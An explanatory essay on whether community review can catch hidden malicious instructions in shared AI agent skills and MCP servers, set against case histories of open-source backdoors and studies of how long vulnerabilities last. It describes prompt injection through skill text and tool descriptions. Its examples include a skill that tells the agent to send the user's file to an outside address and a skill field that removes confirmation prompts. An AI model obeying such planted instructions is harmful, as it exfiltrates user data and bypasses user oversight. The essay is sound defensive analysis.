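# Can community review catch hidden malicious instructions in shared agent tools?

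## Shared agent tools, hidden instructions and who reviews them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on a user's behalf by running commands, reading files or calling services. Users extend their agents with packages that other people, usually strangers, write and publish. One common kind is a skill, a shareable folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Another is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. People find both in registries, public sites that list packages for installation.

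In either case the model reads text that the publisher wrote, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places text where a model will read it and take it as a command. A hidden instruction is text in a tool that directs the agent against the user's interest and is not evident to the person installing it. Open source software has long relied on community review, meaning inspection by people the author doesn't control, to catch bad code. Whether this review can also catch hidden instructions depends first on what the reviewers can see.

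### How a publisher's text reaches the model

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires this file to open with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow in ordinary text, with no restriction on their form. A skill can also include scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates.

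The agent loads this material in stages. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). When a task appears to match a description, the agent loads all of SKILL.md, and it opens the remaining files only if the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a harmless skill for PDF documents. When a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fill in a form, Claude reads SKILL.md and then a second file about forms that SKILL.md refers to. Claude can then extract the form's fields by running a bundled script, without loading the script into its context (the text available to the model while it works). A script can therefore run on the user's machine when neither the user nor the model has read it.

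With an MCP server, there may be no folder to open. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The description explains the tool to the model, which uses it to choose which tool to call. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool called get_weather, whose description says it provides current weather information. The official MCP specification recommends that applications show which tools the model has and let a person refuse a call, but it leaves the interface design to developers, so a user may approve a call without ever seeing the description. The specification also allows the list to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorization, so two people who query the same server can get different text.

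### One skill from publication to use

Suppose someone writes a PDF skill like Anthropic's and wants to share it on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. If the author keeps the folder in a public code repository, anyone can inspect it and each later change there. The author can skip this first chance for inspection by publishing straight from a local folder. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload a skill. The security company Snyk (2026) reported in February 2026 that the minimum age was one week.

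According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, publishing creates a version record that nobody can alter. Automated checks then inspect the release. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes these as mainly checks of coherence, meaning whether the name, summary, requested authority and actual content fit what a user would expect. For example, a skill for reading PDF files should not pass if it requires access to a mail account.

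A careful user can next check the tool on its listing page, by reading SKILL.md before installing anything. The page shows the files, version, changelog, downloads, stars and a summary of the scan, although ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of this public summary.

Installing a skill copies its folder, and Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the user has to approve only the copying. The user can still open the files on disk. However, *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that a skill can also depend on software from several package managers at once, and a reader of the skill does not see inside those packages. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 listings that declared a dependency, and 2,830 of them left at least one without a fixed version. A user may therefore receive something different next month from what a reviewer reads today,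 even if the skill's author changes nothing.

Finally, the user asks for a form to be filled in, and the agent loads the instructions and runs the script. Many agents ask for confirmation before they run a command, which gives the user another chance to check it. But the skill's author can influence whether the agent asks, because SKILL.md has an optional field for pre-approved tools. Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, this field removes the prompts for the listed tools while leaving every other tool available. After the script runs, only the record of what the agent did is left to review. A new version of the skill starts the sequence again, and a reader who approved the old version doesn't know what changed.

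### Mistake or intent, script or instruction

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, usually introduced by mistake. The PDF skill would have one if it handled file names so carelessly that a specially named file could trigger a command. A backdoor is a harmful function that someone put into software on purpose, such as sending a copy of every completed form to a private server. The difference lies in intent, so a reviewer cannot always tell from the files alone which of the two they have found.

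*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a skill as malicious when it shows harmful behavior and its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than an incidental bug. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills by intent and harm. It calls a skill malicious if its author designed it to compromise the user, risky if the intent is legitimate but the behavior could do damage, and benign if neither problem appears. A fourth label, suspicious, covers skills whose intent cannot be determined, such as those with unexplained obfuscation.

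The distinction determines who receives a report. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users to report malicious listings to ClawHub and vulnerabilities in a skill's source code to the skill's publisher. A user who mistakes a backdoor for an honest mistake and follows this advice will report it to the attacker.

The harm can also be in different parts of the package, either a script or a written instruction. Liu and colleagues describe a calculator skill whose script gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Programmers and malware scanners have been detecting harmful scripts for decades. Yang and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet-summarizing skill with a written step that tells the agent, under a pretext, to send the user's file to an outside address. The skill needs no code of its own for this, because the agent can already send files. Such an instruction may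 also be harder to judge than a line of code, since the same request could be proper in another skill. Most of the malicious skills Snyk confirmed combined prompt injection with malicious code.

Snyk also describes a case in which the malicious text is outside the package, so reviewing the package would not reveal it. A vulnerable but non-malicious skill fetches a web page containing an attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them.

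### The possible reviewers

Five groups could notice a hidden instruction, and they do not look at the same material.

| Reviewer | What they can inspect | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Repository maintainers | Files and proposed changes in the repositories they run | Packages that authors upload directly to a registry |
| Registry moderators | Listings, user reports, scan results | Text that a remote server supplies only on request |
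| Users | The listing, the installed files, prompts and odd behavior during use | Files they never open, and actions that leave no visible trace |
| Outside researchers | Large parts of a registry at once, and behavior in an isolated test machine | Private packages, code on remote servers, data the registry withholds |
| Scanners (automated programs that judge whether a package looks malicious) | The files of each submitted package, in formats they can read | The author's intent, and anything that arrives after the scan |

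These groups share the work differently on each site. On ClawHub, moderators can hide listings and ban accounts, and several scanners contribute to one audit. The directory skills.sh relies on outside firms. Vercel, which runs the site, says in *About skills.sh* that partner firms audit every listed skill and that the directory excludes those that fail every partner's audit. A skill that one partner passes can thus stay listed even if the others fail it. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes human staff reviewing occasional alerts and confirming or dismissing what an automated agent has already flagged. Accounts of SkillsMP, the largest skill index, conflict. Yang and colleagues list no scanner there, while Pandey and colleagues cite the site's own documentation for automated scanning at install time but did not test it.

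Researchers depend on what a registry publishes. While Xiong and Zhang (2026) were studying ClawHub for *After the Party*, they lost access to the registry's public change history and the text of user comments. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Anyone who wants to read a tool description has to get it from the server or its code.

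Millions of skill files are shared publicly, though many are duplicates. Yang and colleagues reported in November 2026 that SkillsMP had over four million, and they collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub. *GitSkills* (2026) found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories in July 2026 but only 1,877,981 distinct texts, and that count still treats copies that differ by one character as distinct. The official MCP registry held 21,643 servers in August. *Ads for Agents* (2026) gives 21,587 for the directory PulseMCP in November, and *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives 61,213 for another, Glama. These lists overlap, so their sum would overstate the number of distinct servers.

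Anyone trying to review every skill on ClawHub would have to keep up with new listings as well as read the existing ones. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 91 days later, a net gain of about 350 a day. At ten minutes per skill, reading the new ones would have taken about 58 hours of work every day, not counting updates.

### Raymond's claim and its conditions

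The best-known case for community review is the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which drew on the development of the Linux operating system. Raymond's slogan was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His more careful version was that, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will pin down almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone, though not necessarily the same person.

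Community review can catch hidden instructions only if people read the skill's text. A thousand users who install a skill without opening SKILL.md have not reviewed it. Those who do read it must also be able to recognize the fault. Raymond was writing about bugs, which people often notice because a program crashes or gives a wrong answer. Someone who plants a backdoor or a hidden instruction tries to prevent such symptoms, so a reviewer may have to find it without any. Whoever recognizes it must then be able to tell someone with the power and the will to act. A moderator can take down a listing, but because installation makes a copy, a takedown does not by itself remove the skill from machines that already have it.

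If any one of these conditions fails, the size of the community makes no difference. Raymond's claim is therefore best read as conditional, and the evidence on agent tools has to be checked against each condition separately.

### Measuring a check

Three figures describe how well a reviewer or scanner performs. In an invented registry of 200 skills, 10 are malicious and 190 are harmless. A scanner flags 27 skills, 8 of them malicious.

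- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of malicious items that the check flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious: 8 of 27, or about 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags: 19 of 190, or 10%.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure in a live registry, because someone must read the packages that the check passed. The weakness of precision is that it depends on how common malicious items are. If the same scanner checked 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, with its recall and false positive rate unchanged, it would flag 80 of the malicious skills and 10 of the harmless ones. Its precision would rise to 89%, even though the scanner had not improved.

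This matters because test collections contain a much higher share of malicious items than registries do. Malicious skills make up 60% of the set Yang and colleagues used, whereas surveys of public registries put the share at anywhere from well under 1% to about 5%. In a registry of 10,000 skills with 1% malicious, the hypothetical scanner would flag 80 malicious skills and 990 harmless ones, so a moderator checking the alerts would open about twelve harmless skills for each malicious one.

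## Case histories of backdoors planted in open source software

Attackers have planted backdoors in open source software for more than twenty years. In the best-documented cases, the people who responded to the attack published dated accounts of who reported it and what they had noticed.

People can discover a backdoor by reading the code and seeing that it does something it shouldn't. They can also discover it by side effect, when they first notice something other than the code, such as a warning message, a slow program or a mismatch between two copies that should be identical. This second route requires the backdoor to have a symptom. Only discovery by reading is direct evidence that source review works.

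| Target | Backdoor entered | Discovery | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (secondary copy) | 4 November 2003 | 5 November 2003 | Mismatch with the main copy |
| event-stream | 5 October 2018 | 20 November 2018 | Odd warning in another program |
| PHP source repository | 28 March 2021 (UTC) | Same day | Developers reading a new change |
| xz Utils | 23 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | High processor use |
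| axios | 31 March 2026 | Same day | Alert from an automated scanner |

### The Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept its source code in a system called BitKeeper. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that some of them disliked BitKeeper, so there was a second copy in an older system, CVS. On 4 November someone edited a file in the CVS copy directly. Two of the new lines looked like an error check but would have given full control of the machine to any program that made one particular, unusual request.

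BitMover produced the CVS copy and ran an automatic nightly check that the published files still matched its own. On 5 November, McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, told the kernel mailing list that the check had flagged a file, but that it was "not a big deal". He had noticed that the new entries lacked the usual reference to a change in BitKeeper. Another developer asked, out of curiosity, to see the new lines. Within 25 minutes of their being posted to the list, a reader named Chad Kitching asked whether this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy replied that he had missed that.

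The automatic comparison found the change, and readers worked out what it was for. The comparison would have flagged a harmless edit just as readily. The readers were quick, but they were looking at two lines that a program had already singled out from the entire kernel, so their speed is little evidence that anyone would have spotted those lines unprompted.

Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, wrote in the same thread that the change could not have reached an official release. Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, thought a distribution (a packaged version of Linux) might have picked it up if it was using the CVS copy. The defence also depended on having a trusted original to compare with. Reviewers have no such original when a package exists in only one public place, as with a skill that its author uploads straight from a local folder.

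### event-stream, 2018

The event-stream package was a small toolkit on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counted 3,931 other packages that used it. Dominic Tarr, the author of event-stream, had 422 packages on npm and had lost interest in this one. When a stranger called right9ctrl offered to help, Tarr gave them the right to publish new versions. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) explained that sharing such rights had been common since npm's early days, and that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

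The new maintainer, right9ctrl, started with harmless changes, and on 9 September 2018 made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless when another account first published it in August. The malicious version of flatmap-stream came out on 5 October, and new installations of the affected event-stream release then fetched it automatically. A reviewer who had read both packages in September would have found nothing wrong. right9ctrl had removed flatmap-stream from event-stream on 16 September, so the newest version in October no longer used it.

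The attack targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code collected private keys from wallets that held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, and had no effect outside Copay's own development setup. Almost everyone who installed it therefore had no damage to notice.

The attack's only visible symptom was an unexpected warning about an outdated encryption function. On 29 October a developer, Jayden Seric, reported that nodemon, a popular tool that included event-stream, was printing this warning. On 20 November a user called FallingSnow concluded that the cause was probably an attack and reported it publicly to the event-stream project. npm says it was notified on 26 November, and it removed the package that day. The malicious version had been available for 52 days. It was available for 24 days before anyone reported the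 warning, another 22 before anyone recognised an attack, and six more before npm removed it.

The project was fairly well known, with more than 2,000 stars on GitHub. Sixty-two people had signed up for notifications about it, but those would not have covered a new version of a different package. Snyk judged that without the warning, the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time. Even with it, the malicious code was downloaded about eight million times. Copay first said it had released no affected builds, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

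### The PHP repository, 2021

The clearest case of reviewers catching a backdoor by reading code comes from PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Someone pushed two malicious changes to its official source repository. Wordfence's *PHP Compromised* (2021) explains that these would have let an attacker run commands on the servers of affected sites. Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main developers, later wrote to the PHP mailing list that, according to the server's logs, the first change arrived on 27 March at 20:58 and the second on 28 March at 09:13 (UTC−7).

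The first change was made under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and described as a typo fix. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), contributors Markus Staab, Michael Voříšek and Jake Birchall were the first to notice it. Voříšek asked what the change did, and Birchall replied that one line would run code sent in a visitor's request. Popov said in an interview, reprinted by DevStyler, that developers found the change "a couple of hours after it was made" during routine review of new changes. They reversed it before it could reach working websites.

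PHP had people who routinely read new changes, and anyone who looked could see that this one did not fix a typo. Popov called the changes "rather obviously malicious". The attacker had used a trusted name but made little effort to disguise the code, so the case shows that reading can catch a crude backdoor quickly but is much weaker evidence about whether it can catch a careful one.

The maintainers also didn't know, when they found the code, how it had got in. Popov assumed that someone had taken over Lerdorf's account, so he removed its access. About twelve hours after the first change, the second arrived under Popov's own name. In the first public announcement, Nikita Popov (2021) attributed the changes to a break-in on the server. He later withdrew that explanation and said the attacker had logged in with passwords, perhaps from a leaked user database. By then the project had moved its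 main repository to GitHub and begun requiring two-factor authentication for its developers.

### xz Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of programs for compressing files. Many Linux distributions include it, and other software relies on its library, liblzma. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates the attacker's arrival to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in hindsight. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024), the same person also replaced a function in another project with a less secure one in 2021, and nobody noticed at the time.

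In April 2022, strangers to the project's mailing list began to complain about the project's slow pace. One of them, "Jigar Kumar", wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered on 8 June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that the project was an unpaid hobby. The complaints continued, and by the end of June he was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks the complainants were probably fake, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Collin's overwork made the attack easier. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, doubts that this is the whole explanation, because paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome help from strangers.

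By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the xz code without anyone's approval. In March 2023 they published their first release and arranged to receive bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. Anyone who followed the normal procedure to report something strange in xz would now be reporting it to the attacker.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the repository inside files that looked like test data. Version 5.6.0 followed the next day and version 5.6.1, with an altered backdoor, on 9 March. Collin confirmed in a statement published by Tukaani (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both releases. The code that activated the backdoor was in those archives but never in the public repository. Distributions built their packages from the archives, whereas a volunteer reviewing the source would normally have read the repository.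 On a system that used the affected package, the backdoor interfered with the SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely. Whoever held a secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

Debian, a large Linux distribution, added version 5.6.0 to its development branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. The affected releases also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which delivers new software continuously, and test versions of Fedora. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to speed up the update, and in late March messages sent under a new set of unknown names urged Debian to take 5.6.1. According to Schneier, the backdoor was discovered only weeks before it would have become part of Debian and Red Hat Linux.

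The backdoor had nearly been discovered earlier. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began to report errors in Red Hat's distributions that the backdoor was causing. The errors reached people with the skill to investigate them, but Jia Tan, a trusted maintainer, explained them away with a false fix, then quietly changed the backdoor to remove the real cause. Cox calls the false fix "a misdirection, but an effective one".

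Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor while running small speed tests, according to a comment he posted under *A backdoor in xz* (2024). He wanted the machine quiet for the tests, but saw that the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the logins it was handling failed at once because of wrong usernames. He measured where the time went and traced it to liblzma, in code that his tool could not match to any named function. Then he remembered a strange Valgrind complaint from his automated tests of the PostgreSQL database a few weeks before. He wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences." Popular retellings say he found it because his logins were slow, but he explained in the comment that he hadn't noticed the delay while logging in. The backdoor did slow logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading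 to ssh server compromise*, posted the same day as the comment, Freund (2024) measured about 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the backdoor and 0.3 without it.

Freund warned Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the release of 5.6.0, and published his findings the next day. Debian immediately went back to an older version. Collin reviewed the project's code and published clean releases on 29 May.

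### Openness or luck

Some people see the xz backdoor as proof that open development works, since a volunteer community caught and dismantled a very sophisticated attack, probably before anyone could use it. Others see it as a disaster averted by chance. According to a 404 Media headline, xz exposed both the vulnerability and the strengths of open source.

Schneier, a security expert, calls the discovery "pretty much" accidental, and the details support him. In none of the accounts did anyone find the backdoor by reading the source. Freund became suspicious because the backdoor was slow and he was running speed tests that revealed the delay. If either condition had been missing, the affected releases might well have gone into stable distributions.

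But openness explains what happened after Freund became suspicious. Although he says he is not a security researcher, he could trace the problem through several layers of other people's software, compare the release archive with the repository and publish the evidence. Two other developers contributed to his first public message. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect affected machines. A customer of a closed product who saw the same processor use could have done much less and might have had to wait for the vendor. Corbet accepts both readings, adapting Louis Pasteur to say that "chance favors the prepared development community".

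Corbet's position seems right, except that the luck depended partly on the community's size. Early releases go to many developers who run unusual tests, and each one adds to the chance that somebody will notice an oddity. Raymond makes a similar argument for having many testers. But this works only for a backdoor that has a noticeable effect on the machines where people are testing. Openness also helped the attacker, who became a maintainer through the same customs that let honest strangers contribute.

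### axios, 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests to web servers, with up to 100 million downloads a week. Cisco Talos (2026) reported that two malicious versions appeared on npm on 31 March 2026 and stayed available for about three hours. According to the project's own account, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (2026), the attacker impersonated someone, set up a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and got remote-control malware onto the lead maintainer's computer. The attacker then took the npm publishing credentials from that computer, and so could release the malicious versions without getting them past anyone reviewing changes in the project's repository.

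According to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* (2026), an automated scanner run by the security company Socket flagged the malicious dependency within six minutes of its publication. Such a scanner inspects the package itself and need not wait for a symptom, so this was closer to reading than to discovery by side effect. But Socket does not run npm, and a quarter of an hour after the alert, the attacker published a version of axios that used the dependency. The malicious versions remained on npm for two hours and 54 minutes. At an even rate, axios would have about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, though many of those would have been of older, clean versions.

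Three hours is much better than the 52 days of event-stream, but two cases don't establish a trend. Axios is one of the most popular packages on npm, so security companies have more reason to watch it than to watch the obscure package where event-stream's attacker hid the malicious code.

### Backdoors that nobody found

Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) collected a much larger sample in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*: 174 malicious packages, dating from November 2015 to November 2019, that were used in real attacks through npm and the Python and Ruby package registries. The collection is now several years old, and its size does not remove the main weakness of case histories, which is that they can include only packages that somebody discovered.

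Published case histories can't show what fraction of backdoors the community catches, because they include only the ones that were found. If the community found five backdoors in major projects, the case histories would be the same whether attackers had planted five (100% recall) or fifty (10% recall). Averages of how long malicious packages stay online have a similar problem. They omit packages that nobody has found yet, so they are too low if those packages tend to last longest.

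Schneier believes that similar operations have succeeded in the past, because it took so much luck to catch the xz backdoor. The inference is reasonable if attackers make such attempts fairly often, but nobody knows how often they do. Corbet notes that there have been few known attempts to put backdoors like this into core free software, "at least, that we have detected". He suggests that the true number might also be small, because a skilled attacker could usually exploit an existing vulnerability instead of spending years on a scheme that might be exposed. But he also thinks that whoever was behind xz is probably running other operations in other projects under other names.

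The record also leaves out some successes of review. A maintainer may reject a suspicious patch as careless and publish nothing, and an attacker may abandon a project whose reviewers ask too many questions. Three discoveries by side effect and two by some form of inspection therefore don't show that side effects catch more backdoors than reading does.

The event-stream and xz cases disprove the claim that publishing source code is enough to expose a backdoor promptly, but they can't show how often review succeeds. To estimate that, researchers need to know how many faults there were to find. They can plant faults, as a University of Minnesota team did with patches for the Linux kernel in a 2021 study, or they can study accidental flaws, because they can often work out when a known flaw was introduced.

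## Measurements of how long flaws last in open source code

Researchers have thousands of examples of accidental flaws and can usually estimate when each one began. Open source projects keep a record of every change, so after someone fixes a vulnerability, a researcher can look back for the change that created it. The time between that change and the fix is the vulnerability's lifetime. In most studies, lifetimes in popular projects run to years, though they would be short if Raymond's slogan held without conditions.

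The studies don't all measure the same interval. Someone introduces a flaw, and later someone finds it. The maintainers then hear about it, write a fix and publish a warning, though not always in that order, and users install the new version. The time before discovery depends on how well people notice flaws, while the later intervals depend on how well they respond.

### Tracing a fix back to its cause

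Most projects keep their code in git, a system that can show which change last touched each line. A researcher can look up the lines that a fix removed and assume that the flaw arrived with them. But those lines often come from several earlier changes, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing a date.

Suppose a fix made at the start of 2020 removes four lines, three added at the start of 2012 and one at the start of 2016. Dating the flaw from the newest line gives a lifetime of four years. Dating it from the change that contributed the most of these lines gives eight years. A weighted average of the dates, (3 × 2012 + 1 × 2016) / 4, gives 2013 and a lifetime of seven years.

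*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested these rules on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced by hand. Their true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. The latest-date rule, which an earlier study had used to get a deliberately low estimate, was 347 days too short on average, and the weighted average was 117 days too long. The most-lines rule picked the right change only about 40% of the time, although its inventors had put its accuracy at 96%.

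Even the weighted average is unreliable for a single vulnerability, because its errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in a large group, so Alexopoulos and colleagues report only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities. With 20, the margin of error is still about 395 days either way.

A flaw sometimes has no single starting date. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, introducing a vulnerability takes at least four changes on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a flaw's lifetime from the first such change to the last part of the fix.

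Linux kernel developers make the search easier by adding a "Fixes" tag to a repair, naming the change that caused the problem. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, calls these tags perhaps the best available proxy for bug counts but still inaccurate, because developers can forget to add them or name the wrong change. In 2005 the developers imported the existing kernel into git as one change, and LWN counts 355 later fixes that point to it. The flaws they repaired are older than that date by an unknown amount. Alexopoulos and colleagues dropped such cases from their test set, which avoids false dates but also removes some of the oldest flaws.

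### Listing the affected versions

The other method relies on public vulnerability databases, whose records often list the versions of a program that a flaw affects. It measures the flaw's lifetime from the release date of the earliest affected version. This works for thousands of packages at once, but only if somebody has correctly identified the affected versions.

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) checked several hundred vulnerability database records by hand and found errors that made flaws' lifetimes look too short or too long. Many records listed only one version, almost always the one that was current when someone found the flaw, which makes the lifetime too short. Others described the flaw as affecting some version "and before", and the database then listed every version ever released, which makes the lifetime too long. After discarding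 the bad records, they had usable lifetimes for only three of the eight cryptographic libraries they studied.

The code-sharing site GitHub based its own estimate on open-ended records of the second kind. According to a footnote in GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), the result "likely skews long" because the flaw often entered the code much closer to the fix.

### Years to discover, weeks to fix

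GitHub found that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, a little over four years, before disclosure. The community then takes 4.4 weeks to release a fix, and an alert takes another ten to reach users. The data covered more than 45,000 active repositories and packages from six registries, up to September 2020. Discovery took up about 94% of the time from introduction to alert, so it would still be by far the longest stage even if the 218-week figure were a large overestimate.

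Studies that measure from when a flaw is reported find much shorter durations. *OSS Myths and Facts* (Iimura, Kamei and colleagues, 2024) found a median of about 87 days from report to fix in two large Apache projects. *SoK* (2026) covers 6,946 kernel bugs reported by syzbot, an automated testing service. The median time from first crash to patch was 35 days, and 13% took over a year.

Delays can also occur after a flaw is fixed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 cases selected because at least a year passed between the first trace of the problem and its public disclosure. The median time to patch was nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days. In many of these cases, maintainers had therefore repaired the code long before most users could learn that they needed the update.

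Blessing and colleagues measured a longer period, from the first affected release to the patched one. Across 201 vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries, the median was 4.18 years. This matches GitHub's figure of 218 weeks only by coincidence, because GitHub measured the time until disclosure. The figure varied widely, from 1.65 years in GnuTLS to 12.43 in Mozilla's NSS. All three libraries protect internet traffic, so they have had more expert attention than most software.

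In the broadest study based on tracing, Alexopoulos and colleagues timed flaws from the change that introduced them to the change that fixed them. Across 11 well-known projects written mainly in C or C++, flaws lasted a mean of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078. Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, had the shortest average, at about two years, and the network tool Tcpdump had the longest, at nearly nine.

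OpenSSL, another of the cryptographic libraries, appears in both studies and allows a rough check on the methods. The median lifetime of its vulnerabilities is 4.1 years by affected versions and 6.9 years by tracing. The delay between writing code and releasing it to users is unlikely to explain all of this gap. The two samples are nearly equal in size but not identical, and the rest of the gap is probably measurement error. Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL do seem to have lasted for years, but the estimates are too imprecise for the decimal places to be reliable.

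*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) compared how long vulnerabilities lasted in package registries for different programming languages, again counting from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one. The average ranged from 847 days for Crates, the Rust registry, to 1,473 days for RubyGems.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Earliest version listed as affected | Disclosure | Typically 218 weeks (4.2 years) |
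| Blessing and colleagues | First affected release | Patched release | Median 4.18 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Change that introduced the flaw | Change that fixed it | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Akhavani and colleagues | First vulnerable release | First fixed release | Averages of 2.3 to 4.0 years |
| Iimura and colleagues | Report | Fix | Median 87 days |
| *SoK* | First crash | Patch | Median 35 days |

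### Symptoms matter more than the number of readers

Ordinary bugs surface much sooner than vulnerabilities do. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) used Fixes tags to date 125,183 kernel bugs of every kind and found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues had found a median of 3.7 years for kernel vulnerabilities. The two studies use different samples and methods, but the difference is what one would expect if people mostly notice bugs through their effects, since a missing security check may have no effect until someone exploits it.

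One of Qu's examples is a bug that lasted 19 years in the kernel's networking code, which is public and part of one of the most widely used programs in the world. A developer introduced it in 2006 while fixing a different bug. It made the kernel fail to free a small piece of memory, and the developer who eventually fixed it had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce the fault.

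Akhavani and colleagues found that growth in the number of contributors was not accompanied by shorter lifespans for flaws. Over their study period, the average lifespan rose from 1,056 days to 1,956. GitHub concluded that a critical flaw gets through code review as easily as a minor one. The year's vulnerabilities in npm's most-used packages were only low or moderate in severity, which fitted the idea that having many people look at code helps catch the most serious flaws, but the biggest PHP packages had critical ones.

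However, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code had a shorter life than the average line in the same project, which is some evidence that the search for vulnerabilities removed it faster than ordinary rewriting would have. They also found that lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when a flaw's chance of discovery stays the same however old it is. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is about 22% a year. If reviewers had caught nearly every easy flaw early, the chance would fall with age as only the hard ones remained. The steady rate seems more consistent with people finding flaws in no particular order.

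These figures exclude flaws that reviewers caught before the code was merged. The studies can therefore show that review is slow to find flaws it initially missed, but they can't be used to calculate what share of flaws it misses.

### The flaws that nobody has found yet

Like the case histories, lifetime studies leave out flaws that are still undiscovered, which makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. For example, ten flaws might enter a project on the same day in 2016. People fix six of them after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 years, and the other four will take 12, 14, 16 and 18 years. A researcher in 2026 would see only the first six and report an average lifetime of 2 years, although the true average for all ten is 7.2 years.

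If the researcher repeats the study in 2031, it will include two more flaws, and the average will be 4.75 years. The average will be higher because those flaws took longer to find, not because review has got worse. Part of the increase that Akhavani and colleagues found could have the same cause, because a registry must exist for years before anyone can find a years-old flaw in it.

Survival analysis partly corrects for this by counting unfinished cases as having lasted "at least this long". In the example, eight of the ten flaws survive the first year, six the second and four the third, so 40% last more than three years. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, applied this method to 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities. They followed each through six long-supported versions of the kernel, including cases where developers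 had not yet fixed the vulnerability in a given version. But someone had already found all of these vulnerabilities. The method can't include the four late flaws in the example unless the researcher knows they exist.

Comparisons over time are also skewed. Bugs introduced in 2022 cannot yet have ten-year lifetimes, so Qu prefers to compare the share found within one year. This share rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those from 2022, which Qu calls real progress. Some of the rise probably is, since automated testing improved greatly in those years. But the data include only bugs whose fixes carry a tag, and the tag was still rare in 2015. A 2011 fix for a bug introduced in 2010 would almost never have carried one, so the 0% mostly reflects how developers kept records.

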